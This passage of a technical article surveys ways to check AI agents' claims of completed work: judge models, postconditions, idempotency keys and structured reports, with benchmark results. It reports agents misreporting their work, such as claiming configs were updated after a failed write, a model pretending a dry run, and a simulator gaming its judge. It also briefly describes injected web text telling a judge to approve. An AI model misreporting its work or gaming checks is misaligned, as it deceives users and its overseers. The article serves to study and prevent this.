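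*AgentTrustCI* has a separate rule for claims of action. It fails an answer that contains a phrase such as "I saved" if the agent called no tool whose name suggests a write. According to its documentation, such a name doesn't prove that the call succeeded, so the failed `write` would satisfy the rule, as it satisfies Rubino's.

Failed reads can still lead to unwanted changes. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes simulated airline bookings in which a lookup fails and the agent changes the booking anyway, without the information it needed. The change goes through and returns a success status, so the agent's statement "I've changed your booking" is true. Agents made fewer of these unsupported changes when they had to stop, hand the case to a person or look the information up again, but they also finished less of the work on their own.

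## Asking another model whether the reply is true

A second language model can check a claim like "Your note is in notes.md", which contains no total to recalculate and none of the verbs on Rubino's list. The model can interpret the sentence, look in the trace for a call that wrote `notes.md`, and check whether that call succeeded. Developers call a model in this role a *judge*. A judge is the most direct kind of claim guard because it compares the meaning of the reply with the record of what happened.

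A judge model that is given the trace only has to check whether the trace supports the agent's claim. This is easier than the task in the early Carnegie Mellon monitor, where the model had to decide whether a number was right.

### One reply against a short trace

Suppose three services share one settings file, `old.yaml`. The user asks an agent to copy each service's settings into that service's own config file, delete the old file and email Ana about the move. The agent reads the old file and then makes five calls:

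| Call | Action | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `write` to `app.yaml` | Success | File written |
| 2 | `write` to `db.yaml` | Success | File written |
| 3 | `write` to `cache.yaml` | Error | Permission denied |
| 4 | `exec`, with the command `rm old.yaml` | Success | Exit code 0 |
| 5 | `send_email` to Ana | Success | Message queued |

It replies: "I've updated the configs, and Ana should have the email shortly. The old file is gone."

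A judge can check this in four steps.

1. It splits the reply into claims that can be true or false independently. The first sentence alone makes a claim about files, a claim about an email and a forecast.
2. It ties each claim to the calls that could have made it true. "The configs" points to the three `write` calls.
3. It decides what the claim commits the agent to. After this request, "the configs" means all three files.
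4. It compares that commitment with the recorded results.

| Words in the reply | Calls | What they commit the agent to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've updated the configs" | 1, 2, 3 | All three files have their new settings | False, because call 3 failed |
| "Ana should have the email" | 5 | The agent has sent it | Supported |
| "shortly" | None | The email will arrive soon | The trace can't settle it |
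| "The old file is gone" | 4 | `old.yaml` no longer exists | Supported |

The last claim is true, and it makes the false one more serious because the old file held the only saved copy of the cache settings. The settings are still in the agent's conversation, since the agent read the file first, but the user has no reason to ask for them.

Deleting the old file after a failed write was a bad decision, but the report "The old file is gone" is still true. A judge that confuses bad decisions with false reports will flag true statements like this one. Under the labelling rules of *HINTBench*, if an agent tries to edit a title without permission and then tells the user that the title has changed, the attempt and the report count as separate faults.

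### What the words commit the agent to

The third step is the hardest. The judge needs the user's request as well as the trace, because "the configs" means three files only if the user asked for three. Plurals and totals often hide one missing item. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In the largest group, with 110 claims, the agent described work as complete or correct when an identifiable part of it wasn't. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the code.

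"Ana should have the email shortly" implies that the agent sent the email, even though it is worded as a prediction. If call 5 had failed, the sentence would be a false success claim, but claimproof would probably treat it as hedged and let it through.

An agent's claim can be hard to judge when it is hedged with "should". In one of the cases from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally" and would not hang. It hung when the user tried it. The researchers counted the claim as unsupported because the agent's report as a whole went beyond what the test had established. Another annotator could reasonably have accepted the claim because of the hedge.

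Sentences such as "The old file is gone" and "the configs have been updated" describe a state of the world without identifying who caused it, so they may be true whatever the agent did. If somebody else had already deleted `old.yaml`, call 4 would have returned an error, but "The old file is gone" would still be true. A judge that treats every error as proof of a false claim would raise a false alarm.

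The agent may also make the intended change another way. Suppose that after call 3 fails, it uses a shell command to write the new settings to `cache.yaml`, and the command exits with code 0. Then "I've updated the configs" is true. OpenClaw's fingerprints can't connect the two calls, but a judge can tell from the command that it concerns the same file. The judge still has to decide how much the exit code proves, since a search-and-replace command can exit with 0 after finding nothing to replace.

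A judge can also be too strict about evidence. Yang and colleagues describe an agent's report that `npm install`, a command that installs JavaScript packages, had generated `package-lock.json`. The file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. Their automated judge flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file existed.

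### Failures that the reply leaves out

If the agent writes only "I've updated app.yaml and db.yaml" after a write to another file has failed, every claim in the reply is true. Checking each claim can't reveal the failed write, because none of them mentions it. The judge therefore also has to check whether the reply tells the user about each unresolved failure in the trace.

| Reply | Are its claims true? | Does it report the failed write? |
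|---|---|---|
| "I've updated the configs." | No | No |
| "I've updated app.yaml and db.yaml." | Yes | No |
| "I hit a few permission hiccups, but the configs are updated." | No | No, it suggests that the agent got past the problem |
| "Most of the configs are updated." | Yes | Too vaguely, because the user can't tell which one is missing |
| "I've updated app.yaml and db.yaml, but I couldn't write cache.yaml." | Yes | Yes |

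A reasonable test for a vague acknowledgement is whether the user could tell from the reply alone what still needs doing. Even the last reply barely passes, since it omits that the missing settings were in the deleted file.

A judge that checks only for false claims can make omissions more common. If it flags "I've updated the configs", the model can pass by deleting the claim without mentioning the failure. Yang and colleagues warn that scoring agents only on the absence of false claims rewards this. They suggest scoring three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges everything, and checking that the accurate one scores highest. They also recommend that a correction name the claim, the record that contradicts it and the part of the work that was done. In this example, the correction would be that call 3 failed and the other two files are fine. Nobody has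 yet tested whether such corrections improve replies.

### How well a judge does on real reports

Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of reports from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

They then built a judge, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and everything that came before the report in the trace, finds the claims it can check, and gives a verdict on each with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions are based on the kinds of error the researchers found in the 339 withdrawn claims. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

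The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims flagged | 421 | 289 |
| False or unsupported claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Supported claims flagged | 42 | 78 |

One of the strongest models available missed 40% of the bad claims when the researchers asked it a general question, and 13% when they told it what to look for. In one report, the agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", but its code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, while the model given the general question found nothing clearly wrong.

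These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. The scores exclude claims that the annotators couldn't settle from the record, which would be the hardest for a deployed judge to assess. The two setups also differ in more than the list of error types, so the gain may not come from the list alone.

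False alarms also add up over a reply. FaithDetector flagged 2.24% of supported claims, and the reports contained about six claims each. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a reply with six true claims is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0224)^6 \approx 0.13$$

or about one in eight. For a reply with 20 true claims, it's more than one in three.

These rates give an estimate of the judge's share of useful interventions in the invented month of 60 unresolved failures, 45 of them honestly reported. If the runtime called the judge only when the trace contained an unresolved failure, the judge would catch about 13 of the 15 unreported failures and raise about six false alarms. About 70% of its interventions would be useful, compared with 25% for the status guard and 57% for the guard that added word patterns. With the better model, which reports 57 of the 60 failures, the judge's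 share would fall to about 26%. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different tasks and FaithDetector's tests don't measure how well it finds omissions.

Calling the judge only after a failure would also miss much of what Yang and colleagues found. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The user's pull request (a proposal to add the code to a project) therefore hadn't changed. The push succeeded, and a judge could have found the error only by comparing where the agent pushed with the destination in the request.

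### Judges that believed the closing message

Advani got much worse results with judges. He asked five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to read the records of 295 customer-service runs and judge whether the agent had completed its task. He scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

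No judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt. Checklists didn't help, nor did instructions to go through the run turn by turn. Sonnet scored 0.632 even when Advani gave it the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen.

The judges Advani examined relied heavily on tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs that ended confidently 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. Sonnet scored highest, at 0.640, when Advani removed the closing message, compared with 0.576 when it could read everything.

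A claim guard needs the message it checks, but it could split the work between two models. One would turn the reply into plain statements such as "the agent wrote cache.yaml", and the other would compare these with the trace without seeing the original wording. This might reduce the effect of a confident tone, though neither study tested it.

Several differences could explain why FaithDetector did so much better. Advani's judges were older models. He asked them for one verdict on the whole task, whereas FaithDetector gives a verdict on each claim. In some of his failed runs, the tool calls may all have succeeded but made the wrong change, which a judge can't discover by looking for errors.

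### Narrow questions with checkable answers

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes also used a judge, but gave it 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions written for each task. They made the questions as factual as possible, preferring, for example, to ask whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it contained sensitive information.

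In one run, the agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. At step 11 it noted that it couldn't read the file and wouldn't be able to attach it, but at step 13 it sent an email saying the handbook was attached. The judge checked the arguments of the email call, found no attachment and marked the requirement as unmet. A status guard would not have flagged the call, because it had succeeded. A guard that checks only the reply to the user would also have missed the false statement, because it was in the email.

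People checked the judge's verdicts on about a tenth of the runs, 408 from each institute. They agreed with 405 of Singapore's (99.3%) and 390 of Korea's (95.6%). These figures cover every kind of requirement, of which false claims were probably a small part. The agents met most requirements, so a judge that always answered "yes" would also have agreed with people most of the time. Agreement on entire runs was lower, at 91.7% in Singapore's sample, because a run with many questions has more chances for disagreement.

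Most disagreements were about interpretation. In one task, the agent had to summarise a project's issues without revealing secrets in them, but it read only their titles. The judge praised this as an effective way to protect the secrets. The human reviewer objected that the agent had skipped the part of the task that would have tested it.

A runtime could ask similarly narrow questions about tool failures. After call 3, it could insert the file name from the trace into a template and ask the judge, "Does this reply tell the user that the agent could not write cache.yaml?" The judge would no longer have to decide which parts of the reply matter. But the runtime can't write such questions for failures it hasn't recorded, so it would still need a general check to catch problems like a push to the wrong repository or a missing attachment.

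### Errors that the agent and the judge share

If the agent and the judge tend to misread a result in the same way, the judge will approve the agent's mistake. For example, a mail tool's "queued" may mean only that the message is waiting to be sent, but if the agent reads it as "delivered", the judge may well do the same.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) covers a related mistake, in which a model answers without using a tool's result. Soni gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. The tool returned a value that differed from one the model might remember, so the answer showed whether the model had used the result. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result faithfully in 86.33% of cases. In most of its failures (11.80% of all cases), it never called the tool, which ordinary software can detect from the trace. In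 a run that Soni left out of the main results, another model made no calls but still introduced some of its answers with "Per" and the name of a tool.

Soni labeled the answers by majority vote between a set of fixed rules and two judges from different model families. The rules sometimes rejected a faithful paraphrase because it didn't repeat the expected text exactly. The models used tools properly in 71.05% of cases on average according to the rules alone, and in 75.02% according to the majority vote. The judges agreed with each other more than either agreed with the rules. The kappa between the two judges was 0.773, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

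Judges can agree and still be wrong, and Soni notes that they may make the same mistakes. One of the judges was a Qwen model, as were eight of the tested models, so he checked it for favouritism. It was about six percentage points stricter than the other judge on both Qwen and non-Qwen models. This is evidence against a bias towards its own family, but a judge can make the same mistake as another model without favouring it. Models ignored the tool's answer most often in finance, perhaps because they had memorised plausible share prices. A judge that had memorised similar prices might accept the same wrong one.

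*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is more exposed to this problem. One small model, Qwen3-8B, plans the work, prepares the calls, runs the tools and checks the results, with different instructions for each role.

However, their system checks each result before the next step and makes a new plan if the check fails. In the config example, a check after call 3 could have stopped the agent from deleting the old file. A judge that waits for the reply can only warn the user about the deletion.

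### Text that misleads the judge

The trace contains material from web pages, emails and files as well as the runtime's own records. A web page the agent has read might contain a claim that all the files are up to date, or an instruction for any model reading it to approve the reply. Newer models aren't always better at resisting such instructions. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against instructions hidden in content, though additional safeguards close the gap in practice.

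Training can produce misleading text without an attacker. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to simulate tool outputs and a judge scored them. The simulator began adding assurances of success to its outputs, which raised its scores but didn't make it more accurate. An agent trained against an imperfect judge could learn something similar.

The runtime can reduce the risk by keeping its own records separate from outside text. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a runtime that issues a receipt for every tool call, signed with a secret key. The model can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the key, and text on a web page that resembles a tool result has no valid signature. The runtime compares the model's claims with the receipts, and Basu reports that it detects 94.2% of references to invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong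 counts. A receipt proves only that the tool returned a particular result, which may itself be wrong.

### Delay and cost

In Advani's tests, a call to a judge took about four seconds. If the judge rejects a reply and then checks the new one, the user waits about eight seconds plus the time the agent takes to rewrite the reply. Long traces also cost more for the judge to process.

A four-second pause while another model checks the reply may be reasonable when an agent reports on a long coding task. When users in the recorded coding sessions challenged a bad claim, resolving it took a median of three more user messages and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent activity. The same pause after every reply in a quick chat would be much harder to justify.

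Advani also trained a small classifier that works from the words in the record and takes 1.19 milliseconds. When each method could flag a tenth of the runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong, and it did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It has only learned which wording tends to accompany failure, so it can't point to a false claim. It could select runs for a judge or a person to read, but a runtime couldn't use it to tell the model what to correct.

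### What Anthropic reports about its own models

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic calls the model's honesty in agentic settings "markedly improved". Its example is that the model is much less likely than earlier ones to leave flaws in code unreported. This is related to claiming that a failed call worked, but isn't the same. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

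*Section 4a*, a page of third-party notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or two in a million. In one case, the model pretended to do a trial run while posting to GitHub.

This is consistent with the finding that 37% of coding reports contained a bad claim. The monitoring checked all completions for dishonest conduct, and many of them probably reported no finished work. Yang and colleagues looked only at work reports and counted every false or unsupported claim, including honest mistakes. For developers of guards, a useful figure would be the share of runs with an unresolved failure in which the reply concealed that failure.

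### Structured completion reports

Much of the judge's difficulty comes from ordinary prose. The runtime can avoid some of it by requiring a structured report in which the agent lists each effect and the call behind it:

```json
[
  { "effect": "write app.yaml",   "call": 1, "outcome": "done" },
  { "effect": "write db.yaml",    "call": 2, "outcome": "done" },
  { "effect": "write cache.yaml", "call": 3, "outcome": "failed" },
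  { "effect": "delete old.yaml",  "call": 4, "outcome": "done" },
  { "effect": "email Ana",        "call": 5, "outcome": "done" }
]
```

Ordinary software can check that each call exists, that its arguments fit the effect and that the outcome matches the recorded status. If the agent had put "done" beside call 3, a single comparison would catch the mismatch. The software can also require an entry for every mutating call, so the agent can't leave out a failed one. It can't easily tell whether the agent forgot part of the request and never made a call for it.

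The comparison with the trace is essential because agents also fill in forms incorrectly. Advani examined agents that finish a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. The agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had such a status. This figure excludes two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished.

A more detailed form can help, as Zhu and colleagues found with their separate fields. Yang and colleagues propose that each claim of completion also state the version of the work, the conditions of any test and what remains unchecked. In the plugin example, the agent would have reported that the plugin started on its own with a stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

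A required format can fail too. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested a runtime that ended a run if the model left out a marker reporting its progress. Missing markers ended 22.7% of the runs, usually while the agent was clarifying the request. Premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. It recommends taking the state of the work from the runtime's events where possible. In the report above, the runtime could fill in the call numbers and outcomes and leave only the descriptions to the model.

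Even a perfect record of the tool calls doesn't correct the agent's message, which is what most users will read. The record can show that call 3 failed while the message still begins "I've updated the configs". The runtime could generate the message from the record with a template, which would be accurate but stiff, and couldn't explain why the missing cache settings matter. Or it could ask a judge model to compare the message with the record. The judge would have less to read than the full trace, but would still have to decide which files "the configs" covers.

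## Checking the outside world instead of the tool's word

If a mail server accepts an email and then drops it, a judge that compares the agent's reply with the trace can't detect the failure, because the trace contains only what the tools returned. To detect failures like this, a guard has to check something other than the tool's result, such as the mail account, the disk or the payment provider's records.

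### Success can mean "accepted", and an error can mean "no answer"

Many services return success when they accept a request, before they have carried it out. The tianpan.co blog post *When Tools Lie* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has sent a confirmation email and credited a refund. Both calls returned success, but a week later neither the email nor the money has arrived. The request may be in a queue that no program is processing, or a spam filter may have discarded the message after the mail provider accepted it. A tool that creates an invoice and emails it may return a single success value after only creating the invoice.

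A tool can also report a failure after doing the work, as OpenClaw's edit tool reportedly did. When a call times out instead, the action may have finished, failed or still be running, as the software vendor Akka notes in its guide *How do you retry an agent step without repeating its side effect?*

A status guard therefore misses the lost refund and raises a false alarm about a payment that went through.

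### Postconditions for a file, an email and a refund

A *postcondition* is a statement of what must be true in the world if a tool call had its intended effect. The runtime checks it with a separate read, which is safe to repeat because it changes nothing.

| Call | Postcondition | Where the runtime can look | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write `notes.md` | The file exists at that path and contains exactly the text the agent sent | The disk | Almost nothing |
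| Email Ana | The Sent folder holds exactly one copy of this message to Ana | The mail account | Whether it reached her inbox |
| Refund €40 on an order | The payment provider lists one completed €40 refund for that payment | The provider's records | Whether the customer's bank has credited it |

The file is the easiest to check because the runtime can read it back from the same disk straight away. A refund is nearly as easy if the provider's records are up to date. For an email, the runtime can usually confirm only that the message left the account, and even that may take a while. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces LIMBO, a test environment with six simulated services modelled on common commercial ones. Its billing service lists new charges immediately, its search of sent mail lags by 120 seconds, and one of its social networks has no way to list posts.

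A loosely written postcondition can pass when the call failed. If `notes.md` already existed, a check that the file exists passes even though the new text was never written. A check for any refund on this order would pass because of a refund issued last month. A check for at least one email would pass even if the agent had sent two.

### Verify before retrying

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, by Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, puts the check in a wrapper, a layer of code between the model and the tool. "Non-atomic" refers to calls that can end in some state other than a clear success or a clear failure. The wrapper works as follows (a paraphrase of the published algorithm):

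```text
run the call with key k
repeat up to N times:
    if the response is a success:           return success
    if the response is a definite failure:  return failure
    if the response is ambiguous:
        wait, then check the postcondition
        if it is true:      return success
        if it is unknown:   go round again
        if it is false:     run the call again with key k
return failure
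```

The key *k* is a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request. The check has three possible results because a read sometimes can't show whether the call took effect, for instance when new records are slow to appear.

The wrapper checks the postcondition only after an ambiguous response, such as a timeout. It accepts a clear report of success without checking, so it would not detect the dropped email.

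The published loop also ends too early. The experiments allowed one retry, and with *N* = 1 the loop runs the call again and returns "failure" without checking the second result. The researchers' actual code may handle this differently, but anyone who copies the algorithm should check the postcondition once more at the end. They should return "unknown" if that check is inconclusive, since "failure" may prompt the agent to try again.

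Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. They ran each task 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it at each of three fault levels, 300 runs in total. At the highest level, the chance of a timeout was 35%.

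| Task and fault level | Runs with a duplicate action: no wrapper | Wrapper | Task success: no wrapper | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

On the invoice task at the highest fault level, the agent without the wrapper reached the correct final state in 96% of runs but repeated an action in 76%. Checking only the final state would have missed most of those repeats.

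The comparison favors the wrapper, because the prompt for the other runs told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. The paper also calls the drop in duplicates significant in every setting, but two of the six p-values are 0.0502 and 0.0622, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues tried a version that checks after an ambiguous response but never retries. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the full wrapper and 58% and 42% for blind retries. Most of the improvement over blind retries seems to come from the check, and the retry may add as much risk as benefit.

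Li tested the same method on four newer models, measuring exactly-once success, which means the agent did everything required and repeated nothing. The wrapper raised the weakest model's score from 59% to 62% and changed the other three by at most a point. Strong models told to act exactly once already check before they retry, so the wrapper adds little.

### A payment that times out

A guard that makes the model rewrite its reply can cause the agent to repeat an action, such as paying a user's €80 invoice twice.

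1. The agent calls `pay_invoice`, and the provider charges the card.
2. The response gets lost on the way back, so the runtime records a timeout as an error.
3. The agent replies, "I've paid the invoice." This is true, although the agent had no good grounds for it.
4. A guard finds a success claim and an unresolved failure. It withholds the reply and tells the model either to make the call or to admit that it failed.
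5. The model still has its tools, so it calls `pay_invoice` again. The call succeeds, and the model again replies, "I've paid the invoice."

The user has now paid €160. A guard that combined OpenClaw's record of failures with Rubino's word patterns would let the second reply through because its claim matches the latest status.

The simplest precaution is to disable tool calls that change external state while the model rewrites its reply. The model could then write that the payment timed out but may have gone through, which is accurate but leaves the user to find out whether it did.

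The runtime can often use a postcondition check to find out whether the payment went through. Before it sends a correction, it queries the provider for payments against this invoice. If there is one, the agent's original reply was true and the runtime delivers it.

An *idempotency key* makes the repeated call harmless. The runtime attaches a unique label to the payment request and reuses it for any retry. If the provider has already processed a request with that key, it returns the original result without charging the card again.

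Some software retries a call before the timeout reaches the model. When Li added automatic retries like those in many client libraries, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%.

### When the check comes too early

If the runtime looks for the payment and finds none, the payment may still appear later. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, distinguish three situations in which a read finds nothing:

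| What happened to the first request | Retry without a key | Retry with the original key |
|---|---|---|
| It failed for good | One payment | One payment |
| The provider is still processing it | Two payments | One payment |
| It went through, but the read is out of date | Two payments | One payment |

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Take any recovery method that relies only on what it observes and always completes the task within time *T* when the original request never ran. To complete the task, it must send the request again before *T*. Now suppose the original request is merely slow and takes effect after a delay *δ*, and that reads lag behind the truth by *λ*. If

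$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then every read before the retry gives the same answer in both cases. The method therefore sends the request again in the slow case too, and the action happens twice. A smarter model doesn't help, because it would see the same evidence.

LIMBO's results from 25,930 runs with nine models fit the proof. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when it had finished and only the response was lost, but in 56% when the request was still in progress.

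Waiting before checking helps if the delay has a known limit. When requests took effect after 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited 120 seconds achieved exactly-once success in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved it in only 84%.

An unreliable read can also be worse than none. Strong models duplicated about 30% of actions they could read back and 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in LIMBO but might not in a real deployment. In another test, GPT-6 Sol received a notice that the runtime would verify the outcome before any identical retry. The model then asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate on slow requests rose from 50% to 71%.

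When Li made every service accept idempotency keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of slow requests, and none of those retries produced a duplicate.

Having the runtime manage the keys is safer than leaving them to the model. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key, and it used the key correctly in all 40 trials. When the prompt also showed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", the model used the valid key correctly in only 10 of 40. Two larger models made no mistakes on the same test.

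The runtime also has to recognise the retry as the same action. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time window. If a model slightly rewrites an email before resending it, a newly computed key would differ and the service would treat the email as new.

Services also have to support keys and store them long enough. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design for business tools that keeps keys for 24 hours by default. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a checkout protocol that requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its version for MCP tools. If there is no key and no reliable way to check the payment, Akka recommends that the runtime mark it as unresolved and pass it to a person.

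### What a check does to the final report

These experiments mostly measured duplicate actions. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested whether postcondition checks also make an agent's final claims more accurate.

Wang ran the tests in pairs, with the same model, task, starting state and fault in both runs. The fault was a false final status, meaning the tool reported success when the required change was missing, or failure when it was there. In one run, the agent could get evidence from a postcondition check, but Wang removed the check in the other. Software then compared the agent's final claim with the stored state, so the grade didn't depend on how convincing the reply was.

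The check reduced the rate of incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from 18.1 to 37.5 points. This is a net improvement in 40 pairs, and the interval corresponds to between 26 and 54 pairs. A drop of 27.8 points is different from a 27.8% reduction. For example, a fall from 50% to 22.2% is also 27.8 points, but it would remove more than half of the wrong claims.

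The benefit varied widely between models. The figures below assume that each model had a third of the pairs, which fits the published differences exactly.

| Model | Difference | Net pairs improved, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.4792 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.3542 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it, but it didn't make fewer wrong claims because its reports were already cautious enough to avoid them. The check may still help its users. A customer would rather know whether a refund went through than be told "I can't confirm the refund," but a count of wrong claims may miss this benefit because the cautious answer isn't false.

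The check helped more when a tool had done only part of the work but reported all of it as done. The rate of wrong claims fell by 0.5185, equivalent to 14 of the 27 pairs. Wang deliberately made the status wrong in all of these tests, so the results measure how much a check helps when the status is wrong, not how often that happens.

### ThinkingBox: grading the records the agent leaves behind

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* applies the same idea to whole tasks. It opens with a hotel guest who asks an agent for a quiet room. The agent checks the booking and says it has added the request, but the guest finds out at check-in that the booking's field for special requests is still empty.

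ThinkingBox runs agents on 507 simulated tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and office support. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the records, and a second model plays the user. At the end, software compares the records with their expected state. An agent passes the quiet-room task only if the booking contains the request and the support ticket is closed with the right resolution. The agent can make its calls in any order, but a missing or unwanted change fails the run.

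Each model attempted every task 20 times. The table combines results from the post with newer ones from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Share of all runs passed | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 25.25% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 pass almost the same share of runs, but Opus 5 is much more consistent. If each of its runs had an independent 66.5% chance of passing, it would pass all 20 runs on about one task in 3,500. It passed all 20 on nearly half the tasks, so its failures are concentrated in the rest.

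On average across models, 79.9% of failed runs mainly involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from, and some of those agents carried on as if the action had worked. In 10.3%, a call succeeded but made the wrong change, and in 2.9% the agent never attempted the change. Those last two groups probably wouldn't have triggered a status guard. An agent that honestly reports a failure it should have avoided also fails the test, so these figures don't measure how often agents falsely claimed success.

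ThinkingBox can't guard a live agent because someone has to write the correct final records for each task beforehand, and nobody has done that for a request a user has just typed.

### TrueCall: a check after every call

TrueCall avoids this problem by attaching postconditions to tools instead of tasks. A developer can specify once that a non-empty file must exist at the given path after `create_file`, and the rule then applies to every file the agent creates. In *Your Agent Says "Done."*, abhid explains that a hook in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex runs the check after the call, even if the tool returned success. If the check fails, the agent gets a correction before it writes its reply. If the check is inconclusive, TrueCall marks the call as unverified instead of letting it pass.

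abhid, who built TrueCall, tested it on simulated retail tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using tools that sometimes returned success and changed nothing. TrueCall caught every such failure and raised no false alarms. Yet the agents completed hardly any more tasks. After a correction, the agent retried the call only 8% of the time. In 84% of cases, it apologised to the user and moved on.

abhid describes these corrections as ignored. For honest reporting, though, they worked. Without TrueCall, the agent would probably have told the customer that everything was done, whereas the apology at least let the customer know that something had gone wrong.

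The original correction was a polite message that the effect was unconfirmed, with a request that the agent verify it before continuing. abhid replaced it with an order to run the exact call again and not to report success until it was confirmed. Retries rose to 64%, though abhid acknowledges that the sample was small.

I think the correction should depend on the tool. Telling the agent to repeat the call is reasonable when a file is missing, but dangerous when a payment's record hasn't appeared yet. The runtime can require a retry if repeating the call is harmless or the call carries an idempotency key. Otherwise, it should have the agent tell the user that the outcome is uncertain.

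### What a postcondition leaves open

Somebody who knows the tool has to write each postcondition. This is manageable for a tool that always does the same kind of thing, such as `create_file`, but much harder for `exec`, because a shell command can do almost anything and no single condition fits every command. A check attached to a tool also never runs if the agent doesn't call the tool, so TrueCall would miss an agent that claims to have emailed Ana without trying. Rubino's guard fits that case better.

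The runtime can't check some effects directly. For example, it can't open Ana's inbox, or list posts on a network that provides no way to list them. In such cases it can confirm only a related fact, such as that the message left the sender's account, and the agent should report only that fact.

Even when the runtime has verified the outcome, the agent may describe it wrongly. If a check fails, the runtime can mark the call as an error, and Sethi and colleagues found that agents told of a failure in this way almost always reported it honestly. But Zhu and colleagues found false claims of success after visible failures, and a plain instruction to be transparent reduced them only from 22.8% to 9.3%. The runtime therefore still has to compare the agent's reply with the verified outcome.

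The quiet-room test includes such a comparison. An agent can add the request to the booking correctly and then promise the guest a quiet room, which the hotel hasn't guaranteed. Checking the records alone would miss this misleading reply, so ThinkingBox also uses a judge model to check whether the reply mentions that the room is subject to availability. Only 30 of the 507 tasks include this kind of check.
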